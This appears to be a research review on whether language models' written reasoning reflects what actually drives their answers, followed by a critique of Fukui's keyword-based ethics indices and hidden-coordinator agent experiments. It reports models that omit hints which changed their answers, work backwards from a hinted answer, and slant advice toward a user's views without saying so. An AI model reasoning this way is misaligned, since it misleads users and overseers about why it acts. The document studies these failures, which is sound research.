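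On a synthetic reasoning task with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the option the model would mention next was right 96.6% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. A researcher who saw only that a probe could read an option at those points could easily have mistaken the next option mentioned for the model's choice.

The pattern reversed on MMLU. Han and colleagues used an attention probe like Boppana's on Qwen3-8B, and its predictions tracked the final answer far more closely than the option mentioned next. This held even before the text had mentioned any option. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer. The MMLU results in *Reasoning Theater* are therefore unlikely to reflect merely the next word. The cause of the reversal is unknown because the two experiments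 used different models, tasks and probes.

Forced answering can also produce an answer the model had not yet settled on. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, cut reasoning texts at the same points and asked for the answer in two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the text and 16% of the time in the final third. On one mathematics problem, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row under repeated forcing, then reached the correct answer, 46. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which forced answers had agreed on a wrong value, and judged that the model had settled on that value in only about a quarter of them.

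These placeholders are a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop a model as soon as its forced answers agree. They matter less in *Reasoning Theater*, which counted a forced answer only if it matched the model's eventual choice, so placeholders that the model later dropped lowered the score. Some placeholders would still match by luck, especially with only four options.

The point at which researchers read the activations matters too. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, found that the decision became readable late in the reasoning. It also warns that a probe applied at the end may only pick up what the model has already written, so agreement between the probe and the stated reason does not show that the reason existed before the model wrote it.

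### Text written after the answer has settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared text and activations step by step in nine open models on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts activations from inside the network into word probabilities using the operation normally applied to the last layer. If the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a step, they counted the model as committed to it. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by then. They counted a step as aligned if the model had both committed to the answer and written it, or had done neither.

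On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. The share ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a test of planning routes through a graph, to 91.6% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. They classed 58.0% as "confabulated steps", which they interpret as reasoning written after the answer had settled.

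The 58.0% can't be read as the share of mismatches in which the model had already made up its mind. A mismatched step counts as confabulated if the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02, even if that probability is low. A step therefore also qualifies when the text already contains the correct answer but its probability stays low. The measure tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong answer looks uncommitted. According to an appendix, 85.4% of confabulated steps came from runs in which the internal measure did not reach the answer two or more steps before the text did. On MMLU-Pro, the text tended to reach the answer first.

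One of the paper's examples shows another limit of the logit lens. A model derived the minimum value of an expression in one step and stated that it was 16 in the next. The probability of 16 stayed at zero during the derivation and jumped to one when the model stated the answer. At least in that case, the measure seems to have detected when the model wrote the answer rather than when it worked it out, much as Han and colleagues warned.

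Li and colleagues have better evidence that many of these steps were unneeded. When they replaced the text of steps that fell only into the confabulated category, accuracy fell by just 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the model's own answer rather than the correct one. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence the most. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning depending on the benchmark. A Gemma 4 model often reached that sentence after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning. Both models then kept writing, often with phrases that suggested doubt or checking.

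The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, and in 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. The answer was easier to preserve in the first case because the model could still see the intact early reasoning, whereas the researchers removed the later text when they altered the early numbers. Even so, most of the later calculations evidently made little difference, although altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

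### Knowing the answer and settling too soon

Someone who knows the capital of France settles on Paris before writing a word, and this is not a flaw in their reasoning. Much of the early settling on MMLU is probably of this kind. Larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 tended to settle earlier than the smallest one on the same questions, which would be expected if they could recall more of the answers. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Reasoning Theater*, stopping the full model once the probe reached 95% confidence cut the text on MMLU by 67.7% and kept 96.7% of the accuracy. Most of the text was not needed for the answer, although the small loss in accuracy may include errors that further reasoning would have caught. Goodfire adds that "performative" does not imply deception, and that continuing to reason when already confident might be sensible for a model whose only goal is accuracy.

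Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, so simple recall does not explain why the answer settled well before the written reasoning ended. The pattern looks more like solving a problem and then continuing to check the answer than like poor reasoning.

Models can also settle early on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead to the end. The later reasoning failed to correct the mistake, but the study selected only errors, and the model may settle just as early when it is right. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a clearer fault, in which an open model committed to an answer suggested by superficial features of the task, wrote reasoning that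 mentioned the decisive fact, and still gave the original answer. Regardless of exactly when the model settled, this reasoning was ineffective because the decisive fact should have changed the answer and did not.

Early settling is also far from universal. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) made five open models answer at the start of their reasoning and after each tenth of it. The full reasoning raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Random text of the same length made little difference, and reasoning copied from another question usually made the answers worse. Shuffling the words of the original reasoning removed most of the gain. The models were therefore using the content of the text, not just the extra time. By contrast, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*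 (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points.

### Right answers that turn wrong

More reasoning sometimes makes an answer worse. Ballon and colleagues found that models began with a right answer and ended with a wrong one on 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions.

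Lucky guesses could explain much of this. If a model's first answer to a four-option question is a random guess, that guess will have been right for a quarter of the questions it finally gets wrong. The models finished with between 49.0% and 73.1% correct on GPQA Diamond, so guessing alone would make them lose a right answer on about 7% to 13% of questions, which covers the observed range. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options, and the same calculation gives about 2% to 4%, slightly less than the researchers observed. Formatting can also make a model lose a right answer. Qwen3-8B often ended its reasoning with the kind of box used for mathematical answers, which pushed it towards option A when the researchers forced a reply.

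A post on the forum LessWrong, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, examined these losses more closely in Gemma 4 12B. The model had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one on 14.9% of 1,198 questions, or 4.3% by a stricter count. When the author reran the questions with losses, the model lost a right answer again in 46.8% of cases. In about a quarter of cases, it had given the lost answer a probability above 0.9, which is harder to explain as guessing. A commenter proposed keeping the text up to the point where the answer was right and generating many continuations from there. The author replied that even this would not rule out a lucky guess on a hard question.

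The post also reproduces a chart from Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.8 solved fewer SWE-Bench Pro programming tasks at its maximum thinking setting than at the next-highest setting. The result shows that more thinking can lower a total score, but not that the model reached correct solutions and then abandoned them.

### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Experiments on timing can show that the written reasoning was unneeded, but to test whether it misstates the reason for an answer, researchers need to know the real reason. They usually supply one by asking a question, then asking it again with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often left such influences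 out of their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 25% to 39% of the time.

Newer results depend on whether researchers read the chain of thought or the answer shown to the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models questions with six kinds of misleading hint and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint.

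| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who reads only the answer would therefore miss most of the mentions. But the word lists are crude. They miss paraphrases, and they include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint.

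Leaving out a hint does not prove that the stated reasoning is false. Such an experiment shows that the hint changed the answer and that the reasoning did not mention it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) distinguishes this result from the stronger claim that the model chose its answer first and wrote the reasoning to fit. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short account can list every influence. In small models, replacing reasoning that omitted the hint with three dots often changed the answer, so in those cases the model had relied on the reasoning to some extent.

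Zaman and Srivastava also had models write many reasoning texts for each question. When a hint was attributed to a professor, a small Gemma model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 texts. Generating more texts barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or in a visual mark beside an option. The professor result shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone who reads only one text that omits it can't tell that anything is missing.

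Written reasoning is sometimes plainly misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the network's internal computation found that the model had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as a step towards the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes contradictions that Arcuschin and colleagues found without planting any hints. A model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". If it writes a plausible argument each time, at least one argument defends a false conclusion, and something other than the facts about X and Y must have influenced the answers.

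Two models can follow misleading hints equally often but mention them in their reasoning at very different rates. In *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis*, misleading additions to grade-school mathematics problems made previously correct answers wrong in 1.3% of trials with GPT-4o and 1.2% with Claude Sonnet 4, so an output benchmark would rate the two as equally robust. GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned the added material 13.0% of the time and Claude's 75.0%. This gap does not measure how honestly the models report what caused their answers, because in almost all of these trials the addition did not make the answer wrong, so the model had little reason to mention it.

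Agents receive much of their information from tools instead of directly from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the information affects what the reasoning reveals. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives evidence of the user's political views. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. It arrives either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both cases. When the answer matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated an intention to tailor it.

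All 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, were less likely to state that they intended to match the user's views when the evidence of those views came through a tool rather than a user message. They were also less likely to state it when they had to infer the views from raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna found more statements of intent than Claude Haiku 4.5 did in every model, but the main pattern was the same. Some matching answers may not have been tailored, since a model might have taken the same side for other reasons. To reduce this problem, the test included only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence. An agent that reads a user's emails before giving advice may therefore slant the advice towards the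 user's views without saying so in its chain of thought, which may instead discuss, for example, refugees, the budget and the law.

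## Counting words to measure deliberation and recognition of others

Experiments with planted hints can show whether an agent's reasoning mentions what influenced it, but not whether the agent considered the people its choice affects. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist at Kyoto University, tried to measure this by counting words and phrases in the public talk and private monologue of groups of agents. These counts describe the models' output, not their activations.

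### Ten agents under pressure

Fukui ran the ten-agent simulations described earlier with four models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over the 16 turns, a fixed script moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming, threats of exclusion and tests of loyalty. In one turn, the facilitator told the agents to describe their sexual desires in graphic detail.

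The simulations ran in Japanese or English, and the agents received one of four instructions:

- a single sentence telling them that they were members of the group
- four rules without reasons, such as not to pressure other members
- similar rules with reasons, such as that a group loses vital information when a minority stays silent
- a description of the agent as a thoughtful, empathetic person who should trust its own ethical judgment

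Fukui calls the first condition "no ethical instruction", but every agent in all four conditions received a long safety prompt. The prompt's text appears in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), another version of the *Alignment Backfire* study, covering 16 languages ("iatrogenesis" means harm caused by treatment). The prompt lists six principles, forbids sexually explicit content and coercion, and tells agents to check every response against the principles. The four rules repeat much of this. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a few sentences to strict ethical instructions, not the effect of having such instructions at all.

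### The comparison with offender treatment

Fukui distinguishes three things that a test of ethical behaviour might measure. Safety means not producing harmful output. Compliance means reproducing the vocabulary and conduct specified in the instructions. Ethical processing means weighing a dilemma, considering other viewpoints, applying principles consistently and recognising others as particular individuals. A model that refuses a request after weighing its consequences can give the same answer as one that refuses because of a single word in it.

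The distinction comes from two decades of treating sexual offenders. In a theoretical paper also titled *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) describes a man convicted of sexual assault who can explain exactly why his actions were harmful, including his distorted thinking and the effect on his victim. He meets every criterion for insight, but the conditions that could lead him to reoffend have not changed. Fukui calls this "insight-action dissociation". In the four-model study, Fukui writes that clinicians often treat fluent compliance as a warning sign, and cites research in which such compliance did not predict less reoffending.

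### What the indices count

Deliberation Depth (DD) is the number of words and phrases from three lists that appear in an agent's talk and monologue. The lists cover conditions ("if", "assuming that"), other people's viewpoints ("from her perspective") and alternatives ("another option"). The Other-Recognition Index (ORI) is the number of times an agent names another agent plus the number of times it refers to others' circumstances, histories or earlier statements.

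Value consistency measures whether an agent favours the same value each time the script applies pressure. Fukui classifies each response by its main value, such as autonomy, group unity or obedience to authority, then calculates the share of response pairs that match. If three of an agent's four responses favour autonomy and one favours unity, three of the six pairs match and the score is 0.5.

Instruction overlap measures how many of the short word sequences in the ethical instruction also appear in the agent's output. Fukui uses it to measure compliance.

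The Dissociation Index (DI) applies to a whole simulation:

DI = z(monologue share) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Each z is how many standard deviations the simulation is above or below the average. If monologue is one standard deviation above average, protective words are half a standard deviation above and sexual words are half a standard deviation below, DI is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Fukui interprets a high score to mean that the group speaks protectively in public while withdrawing into private thought. But the formula uses totals and does not compare what an agent wrote privately with what it said publicly.

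Two invented passages show what DD and ORI can miss. Suppose a group is about to vote on which member to expel, and one agent writes:

> If Noah has a suggestion, or if Lily has a concern, we could also vote. Alternatively, if Derek prefers, we could vote now instead.

Another agent writes:

> She can't speak up tonight because he is sitting beside her and controls her food. Voting now would punish her for staying silent. I'll ask her alone tomorrow.

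An appendix to a companion study, Fukui (2026), *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, contains English word lists for both indices. By those lists, the first passage scores 6 on DD: three for "if" and one each for "we could also", "alternatively" and "instead". It scores 5 on ORI, for three names and the words "suggestion" and "concern" in the same sentence as a name. Yet every option in it is a vote, and its author considers nobody's position. The second passage scores 0 on both, although its author has worked out why someone is silent, what a vote would do to her and how to find out what she wants.

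The lists catch the kind of passage they were meant for, such as "If we expel Lily, she might freeze; another option is to refuse." They count explicit connecting phrases and names, which often accompany careful thought but can appear without it. In the four-model study's scored examples, "but" also counts towards DD, as in a Llama agent's remark that it is uncomfortable but has no choice but to comply.

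### Scores and profiles

The models' average scores differed widely. Each cell below gives the Japanese score and then the English one.

| Model | DD | ORI | Value consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 45.3 / 43.7 | 285.7 / 265.3 | 0.384 / 0.398 |
| Qwen3 | 40.2 / 39.2 | 114.9 / 122.6 | 0.265 / 0.365 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.4 / 9.2 | 9.6 / 71.8 | 0.411 / 0.386 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 / 4.0 | 54.0 / 54.0 | 0.235 / 0.300 |

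Fukui turned these scores into four profiles. GPT-4o mini is an "Output Filter" that avoids dilemmas without engaging with them, which Fukui compares to denial in offenders. Llama shows "Defensive Repetition", like a model prisoner who has memorised the right answers. Qwen shows "Critical Internalization", which means it deliberates extensively but does not apply that deliberation consistently. Sonnet shows "Principled Consistency", with high scores on all three measures.

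Part of Sonnet's lead comes from writing more. In English it produced about 112,000 characters per agent, against 45,000 for Qwen and GPT-4o mini. Fukui also reports the counts per 1,000 characters, again with Japanese first:

| Model | DD per 1,000 characters | ORI per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 / 0.39 | 6.10 / 2.37 |
| Qwen3 | 1.77 / 0.87 | 5.05 / 2.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 / 0.09 | 3.25 / 1.21 |

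After this correction, Qwen scores above Sonnet on ORI in English, and its DD is about twice Sonnet's in both languages. Fukui therefore calls the "Principled Consistency" label tentative, especially for English. GPT-4o mini's corrected DD in Japanese is about half of Sonnet's, although Fukui describes it as an order of magnitude below both other models in both languages. The logs for Llama did not record text length, so its very low ORI in Japanese may partly reflect short outputs.

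In English, Qwen and GPT-4o mini wrote almost the same amount, yet Qwen used nearly ten times as many DD phrases and more than twice as many ORI references. This difference is harder to dismiss because a few misclassified words could not produce a tenfold gap. The models write differently under pressure, but the counts alone cannot show that one deliberates more than the other.

The value-consistency scores are harder to interpret. Llama and Sonnet have nearly the same scores, but Fukui attributes Llama's to repetition and Sonnet's to principle because Sonnet has a higher DD. Fukui acknowledges that this reasoning depends on DD being a valid measure of deliberation. GPT-4o mini's profile is supposed to have low value consistency, but the example chosen to illustrate it has high consistency because the agent avoided every dilemma in the same way.

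### Using names without recognising anyone

In one experiment in the 16-language study, Fukui told some agents to address specific individuals and consider what each person needed, a technique from group therapy with offenders. In Japanese, these agents used names far more often, and the ratio of group words such as "everyone" to references to individuals fell from about 310:1 to 43:1. But the share of their protective speech that merely appealed to group harmony hardly changed, at 85.8% compared with about 89% in an earlier experiment. A typical sentence was "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together." ORI would give this sentence a point for naming Yuki, although it contains nothing else about her.

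A word list can also produce false matches. GPT-4o mini often said *minasan*, Japanese for "everyone", and the software counted the ending *-san* as a reference to an individual. The model's ratio of group words to individual references was 1.4 to 1 until Fukui removed *-san* from the list, which raised it to 1,555 to 1. This error affected a related measure, not ORI, but it shows how much one entry can change a count based on names.

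In the four-model study, Fukui tried to measure recognition more closely by sorting ORI references into three kinds. "Interior" references contained words such as "worried" or "afraid", "instrumental" ones contained phrases such as "can help us", and "contextual" ones concerned someone's circumstances. Among references in Japanese, 16.2% of Sonnet's were interior, compared with 23.9% of Llama's. But Llama made far fewer references overall, so it averaged only about 2 interior references, compared with about 46 for Sonnet. The categories still depend on particular words and phrases, so "can help us" counts as treating someone as a means even in an ordinary request for help.

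### Comparing the words with conduct

DD and ORI have no independent check, whereas a clinician who doubts a patient's account can compare it with what the patient later does. The man in Fukui's example, who describes his victim's experience fluently, would probably score high on both indices, so a reader of the scores could mistake the pattern that inspired the indices for genuine deliberation.

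The 16-language study allows a rough comparison with how the agents behaved. Its last experiment ran GPT-4o mini and Qwen in a similar scenario in Japanese and compared them with earlier Llama simulations. Fukui recorded how often agents refused the facility's demands when all ten had the safety prompt.

| Demand | Llama | Qwen | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced intimacy | 74.3% | 24.1% | 9.6% |
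| Expelling a member into the cold | 57.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Qwen's DD in Japanese was more than four times Llama's, but Llama refused far more often. The comparison is imperfect because the DD scores come from other simulations, and Qwen and GPT-4o mini ran at a setting that made their text less random. Fukui also notes that Llama's refusals were mostly calls for everyone to protect each other, not objections to a particular act. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that models with a higher DD resist coercion more.

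Fukui credits Qwen with "Critical Internalization" in the four-model study, but in the 16-language study calls its long monologues "verbose non-functional processing" and compares the model to a talkative patient whose insight does not change his behaviour. Qwen produces a lot of reflective text in both studies, and the refusal rates may explain why Fukui judged it less favourably in the second.

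### Repeating the instructions

Fukui expected agents that repeated more of the instructions to have higher DD, ORI and value consistency. Across 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, instruction overlap had a correlation of −0.16 with DD, +0.06 with ORI and +0.26 with value consistency, and none of these was statistically significant. Fukui concludes that compliance and ethical processing are largely separate, but notes that 24 data points give little statistical power. If the combinations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with DD is about −0.53 to +0.26.

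The pooled correlation also leaves out differences between models. Overlap depended mostly on the language and the instruction. In English, it was about 0.3 for the plain rules and 0.5 for the rules with reasons, but in Japanese it was never above about 0.2. DD depended mostly on the model. In English, GPT-4o mini and Llama repeated slightly more of the instruction than Sonnet and Qwen under all three instructions. In Japanese, they did so only under the plain rules. The English results fit Fukui's suspicion of fluent compliance better than the near-zero pooled correlation does, but four models are too few to establish a relationship.

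### What the Dissociation Index measures

The only confirmatory part of the four-model study concerned DI. In earlier results from Llama in Japanese, plain rules had appeared to raise DI, adding reasons to lower it again, and describing the agent as virtuous to raise it. Fukui tested these three predictions for each model in each language. Llama in Japanese matched all three, with effect sizes (g) of 0.80, −0.68 and 0.63. No other combination of model and language, including Llama in English, matched all three.

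Fukui describes the Llama result as a full replication, but the Llama data came from the earlier research, so this appears to be a new analysis of the simulations that suggested the pattern, not an independent test. Months later, Fukui repeated only one of the four conditions, the virtue condition, with Llama and found similar DI scores. The other models had only 15 simulations per condition, too few to reliably detect even an effect of 0.8. The failures to replicate mean that the pattern is not established beyond Llama, but they do not rule out smaller effects.

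Fukui's main conclusion is that the form of an ethical instruction matters only in models with high DD. In both languages, Sonnet's DI was highest when the rules came with reasons and lowest when the prompt described a virtuous agent. The reported means and standard deviations give a g of about 0.7 in Japanese and 0.75 in English for the difference between these two conditions. But the study's strongest confirmatory result, that plain rules changed Llama's DI in Japanese by 0.80, contradicts the main conclusion because Llama is one of the two models with low DD.

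Fukui also interprets a high DI differently from model to model. Fukui interpreted the rise in Llama's DI under rules as harmful dissociation, but wrote that reasons had activated Sonnet's capacity to deliberate when they raised its DI.

GPT-4o mini's flat scores are inconclusive because the model rarely writes monologues. In the 16-language study, it wrote only 12 in ten simulations, a monologue rate of 0.8%. With so few, one or two monologues can noticeably change a simulation's z-score. Fukui concluded that DI "proved invalid as a cross-model measure".

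Even in Llama, DI can rise without agents turning to private thought. When all ten agents received the safety prompt, DI was higher than with no prompt in 15 of 16 languages, which Fukui calls near-universal dissociation. A supplementary table breaks down the change for two groups of eight languages. In the group that includes English, average DI rose by 0.42. An increase in protective words added 0.27 and a decrease in sexual words added 0.20, while a slight decrease in monologue subtracted 0.06. The prompt forbids sexually explicit content and tells agents to avoid harm, so a group that simply obeyed it would get a higher DI. In the other eight languages, which include Japanese, monologue accounted for 0.50 of the 0.81 rise, which fits Fukui's interpretation better.

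The size of the rise in individual languages is uncertain. For Thai, the main text gives a rise of 2.39, the largest of any language, while the supplementary table gives 0.03.

### The case for a coarse measure

Fukui does not claim that the indices are validated, and accepts that keywords can appear without deliberation and vice versa, but argues that even rough counts can reveal a difference that tests of harmful output miss. When the facilitator demanded descriptions of sexual desire, one GPT-4o mini agent thanked everyone for their ideas and listed watercolours, crayons and craft tools. The whole group talked about art supplies and its shared space throughout the simulation. A test for harmful content would pass this reply, but its DD and ORI of zero at least direct a researcher to a transcript in which nobody acknowledged what was happening.

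It is reasonable to use the counts to choose which transcripts to read, but not to treat a low count as evidence of poor ethical processing. An agent that changes the subject could be refusing tactfully, and its words do not reveal whether it was. Fukui also writes that GPT-4o mini produces the safest outputs by conventional measures, but reports no refusal rates or toxicity scores for the four models.

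For the 16-language study, Fukui compared the keyword counts for monologue, sexual content and protective speech with manual labels on 200 utterances and found high agreement (a kappa above 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This suggests that the software can find protective speech, but it doesn't show that the DI formula measures dissociation. For DD and ORI, Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically compared the counts with human judgments. Fukui proposes replacing the word lists with a language model that classifies passages, after testing the model against human judgments. An informative test would need passages of similar length from different models, with the model names hidden from the human readers.

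There is also a possible conflict of interest. Fukui used Claude to help analyse and write up the 16-language study, and therefore left Claude out of the model comparison. The four-model study includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gives it the most favourable profile, but does not say whether Claude helped with the work.

No independent group appears to have replicated these studies or published a critique of them. The developers of all four models have since released newer ones, so the profiles may not describe current systems. Fukui has published the four-model study's data, word lists and analysis scripts, so other researchers could have people label the existing transcripts without rerunning the models.

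Fukui also used DD, ORI and DI in the companion study that printed the word lists, in which agents under a hidden coordinator scored near the maximum on a code review. The DD, ORI and DI scores from that study are not directly comparable with those above. It measured DD only in monologues that the researcher requested at set turns, and its DD word lists include extra phrases such as "maybe" and "part of me".

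## An experiment with a hidden coordinator and a code review

Word counts would be most useful to evaluators if they picked up changes that an output benchmark misses. Fukui claims to have found such a case in 365 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a team of five agents. The agents' private writing varied with how the team was organised, while scores on a code review stayed at 100%. Fukui calls the changes "internal-state distortion", but the evidence is the agents' private monologue and public talk, which are both model output. The study did not examine activations.

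### Teams, instructions and tasks

Some teams had a visible leader. Fukui told one agent to give instructions, evaluate the work and make the final decisions, and the members knew who it was. Other teams had a hidden coordinator that organised the discussion. Fukui told it in its prompt that the members did not know it existed and that its statements were "not directly visible to members". At set turns the members received a summary of the discussion, presented as an update to team policy. The remaining teams had five equal members.

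The experiment tested three team structures, each with and without heavy ethical instructions, making six conditions. The instructions were a long safety prompt much like the one in Fukui's earlier simulations.

In 150 of the runs, 25 per condition, a closed facility ordered the team to choose a member to send out into freezing temperatures by a deadline, and threatened to pick someone at random if they didn't. At turns 9 and 14, Fukui asked the agents to write down privately everything they had thought, felt or noticed, and counted DD in these passages.

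In another 125 runs, the team reviewed a software specification with three planted errors: a logical contradiction, an ethical problem, and an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. A further 60 runs used a clean specification.

### Main results

In the dilemma runs with heavy instructions, DI was higher under a hidden coordinator than under a visible leader (g = 0.975, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). Heavy instructions lowered DD (d = −1.02) and ORI (d = −1.27) across all three team structures. In the code review, every team in every condition found at least one planted error.

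Fukui concludes that an evaluator who measured only behaviour, such as error detection, refusal rates or toxicity, would rate the six conditions as equivalent and miss the changes in DI, DD and ORI.

However, the three indices did not respond to the same conditions. Team structure affected DI but had no detectable effect on DD (p = .295) or ORI (p = .364). Heavy instructions affected DD and ORI but had no detectable effect on DI (p = .379). Because the hidden coordinator raised DI while the safety prompt lowered DD and ORI, "internal-state distortion" covers at least two separate changes in what the agents wrote.

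Fukui registered the following predictions.

| Registered prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|
| With heavy instructions, DI is higher under a hidden coordinator than a visible leader | Supported (p = .001) |
| With heavy instructions, DI is higher under a visible leader than with no leader | Reversed (g = −0.315, p = .264) |
| "Orch × Align" effect on DI | Supported (p < .001) |
| Error detection differs between hidden coordinator with heavy instructions and no leader without them | Untestable, both at 100% |
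| Error detection is equivalent across conditions | Confirmed |
| The number of keyword hits in the review differs between conditions | Not supported |
| DI varies while error detection does not | "Descriptive confirmation" |
| DI and error detection are correlated across conditions | Untestable |
| A hidden coordinator with heavy instructions suppresses feedback | Untestable |

The "Orch × Align" row is probably wrong. The multiplication sign normally indicates an interaction, which here would mean that the effect of team structure depends on the instructions. But the row reports the statistic for the overall difference between team structures. In a supplementary table, the interaction has a p-value of .562, so if Fukui predicted an interaction, the prediction failed.

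The paper's abstract lists "four confirmatory findings", but the body labels two of them exploratory: the coordinator's high monologue share compared with its own workers, and the changes in the workers. A third, the perfect code-review score, made most of the predictions about output untestable. Only the remaining finding, the difference in DI between hidden coordinators and visible leaders, passed a registered test in the ordinary sense.

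### Two tasks and two sets of runs

Fukui measured DI, DD and ORI in the dilemma runs and error detection in the review runs. No team had both kinds of score, so the study contains no example of a team whose private writing had changed but whose work was still flawless. Perhaps a hidden coordinator affects private writing only when the team is under threat, and the review teams wrote much as they would have under a visible leader. In that case, there was no change in the review runs for the output test to miss.

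Fukui acknowledges that the two tasks differ in subject and difficulty, that these differences may partly explain the contrast, and that measuring both things on one task would provide stronger evidence. Fukui nevertheless treats the contrast as established in the discussion and conclusion.

For the dilemma, the paper prints one agent's reflections from each team structure. The visible leader and the member of a leaderless team both write that their team refused to choose anyone, while the hidden coordinator writes that it does not know whether anyone was removed. The share of teams that refused would be the natural output score to compare with DI, since both would come from the same conversations.

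In the dilemma with heavy instructions, hidden coordinators wrote an average of 981 words of public talk, compared with 1,433 for visible leaders. An evaluator who read only the public messages could have noticed the difference.

ORI may also be a measure of public output. According to the methods section, Fukui counted ORI in private text, but according to the appendix, the count used public talk. If the appendix is right, the largest effect of the heavy instructions appeared in messages that every member could read, so the claim that behaviour-based evaluation cannot detect it is wrong for ORI. The claim could still hold if the methods section is right.

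### What the error-detection score measured

Fukui scored the reviews by counting keywords linked to each planted error. By this score, teams found the contradiction in 99.2% of runs, the SQL injection flaw in 98.4% and the ethical problem in 100%. The headline figure of 100% is the share of runs in which teams found at least one of the three, which is an easy standard. A stricter standard would have made little difference, since teams found all three errors in 122 of 125 runs and missed only one in each of the others.

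The clean specifications cast doubt on the score itself. All 60 runs with a clean specification produced keyword hits.

| Keyword category | Average hits, errors planted | Average hits, clean specification |
|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| SQL injection | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Ethical problem | 28.6 | 20.5 |
| All categories | 46.2 | 24.6 |

Fukui replies that the keyword list mixes terms specific to the errors with general terms about security and design, and that the clean runs were meant to establish a baseline, not to score zero. This is a fair defence of the averages, because hits rose about sixfold for the contradiction and nearly fourfold for SQL injection when the error was present, so the teams clearly reacted to something in the flawed specification.

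It is a weaker defence of the detection rates. A detection rate is informative only if clean documents usually fail the test. If one hit in any category was enough, the clean specifications would also score 100%. Requiring a hit in the right category might not help much. If hits were randomly distributed, an average of 1.2 contradiction hits per clean run would still put at least one in about 70% of clean runs, and an average of 2.9 SQL injection hits would put at least one in about 94%. Real hits probably cluster, which would lower these figures, but we cannot tell by how much from the averages alone. The ethical category is the least informative, because the teams discussed privacy and surveillance at length whether or not a problem had been planted.

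Human readers could have settled this by checking whether each review identified the actual error. Fukui had registered such an evaluation but cancelled it because the perfect scores from the keyword count left no differences between conditions for the readers to assess. That decision relied on the same count whose accuracy the readers could have tested.

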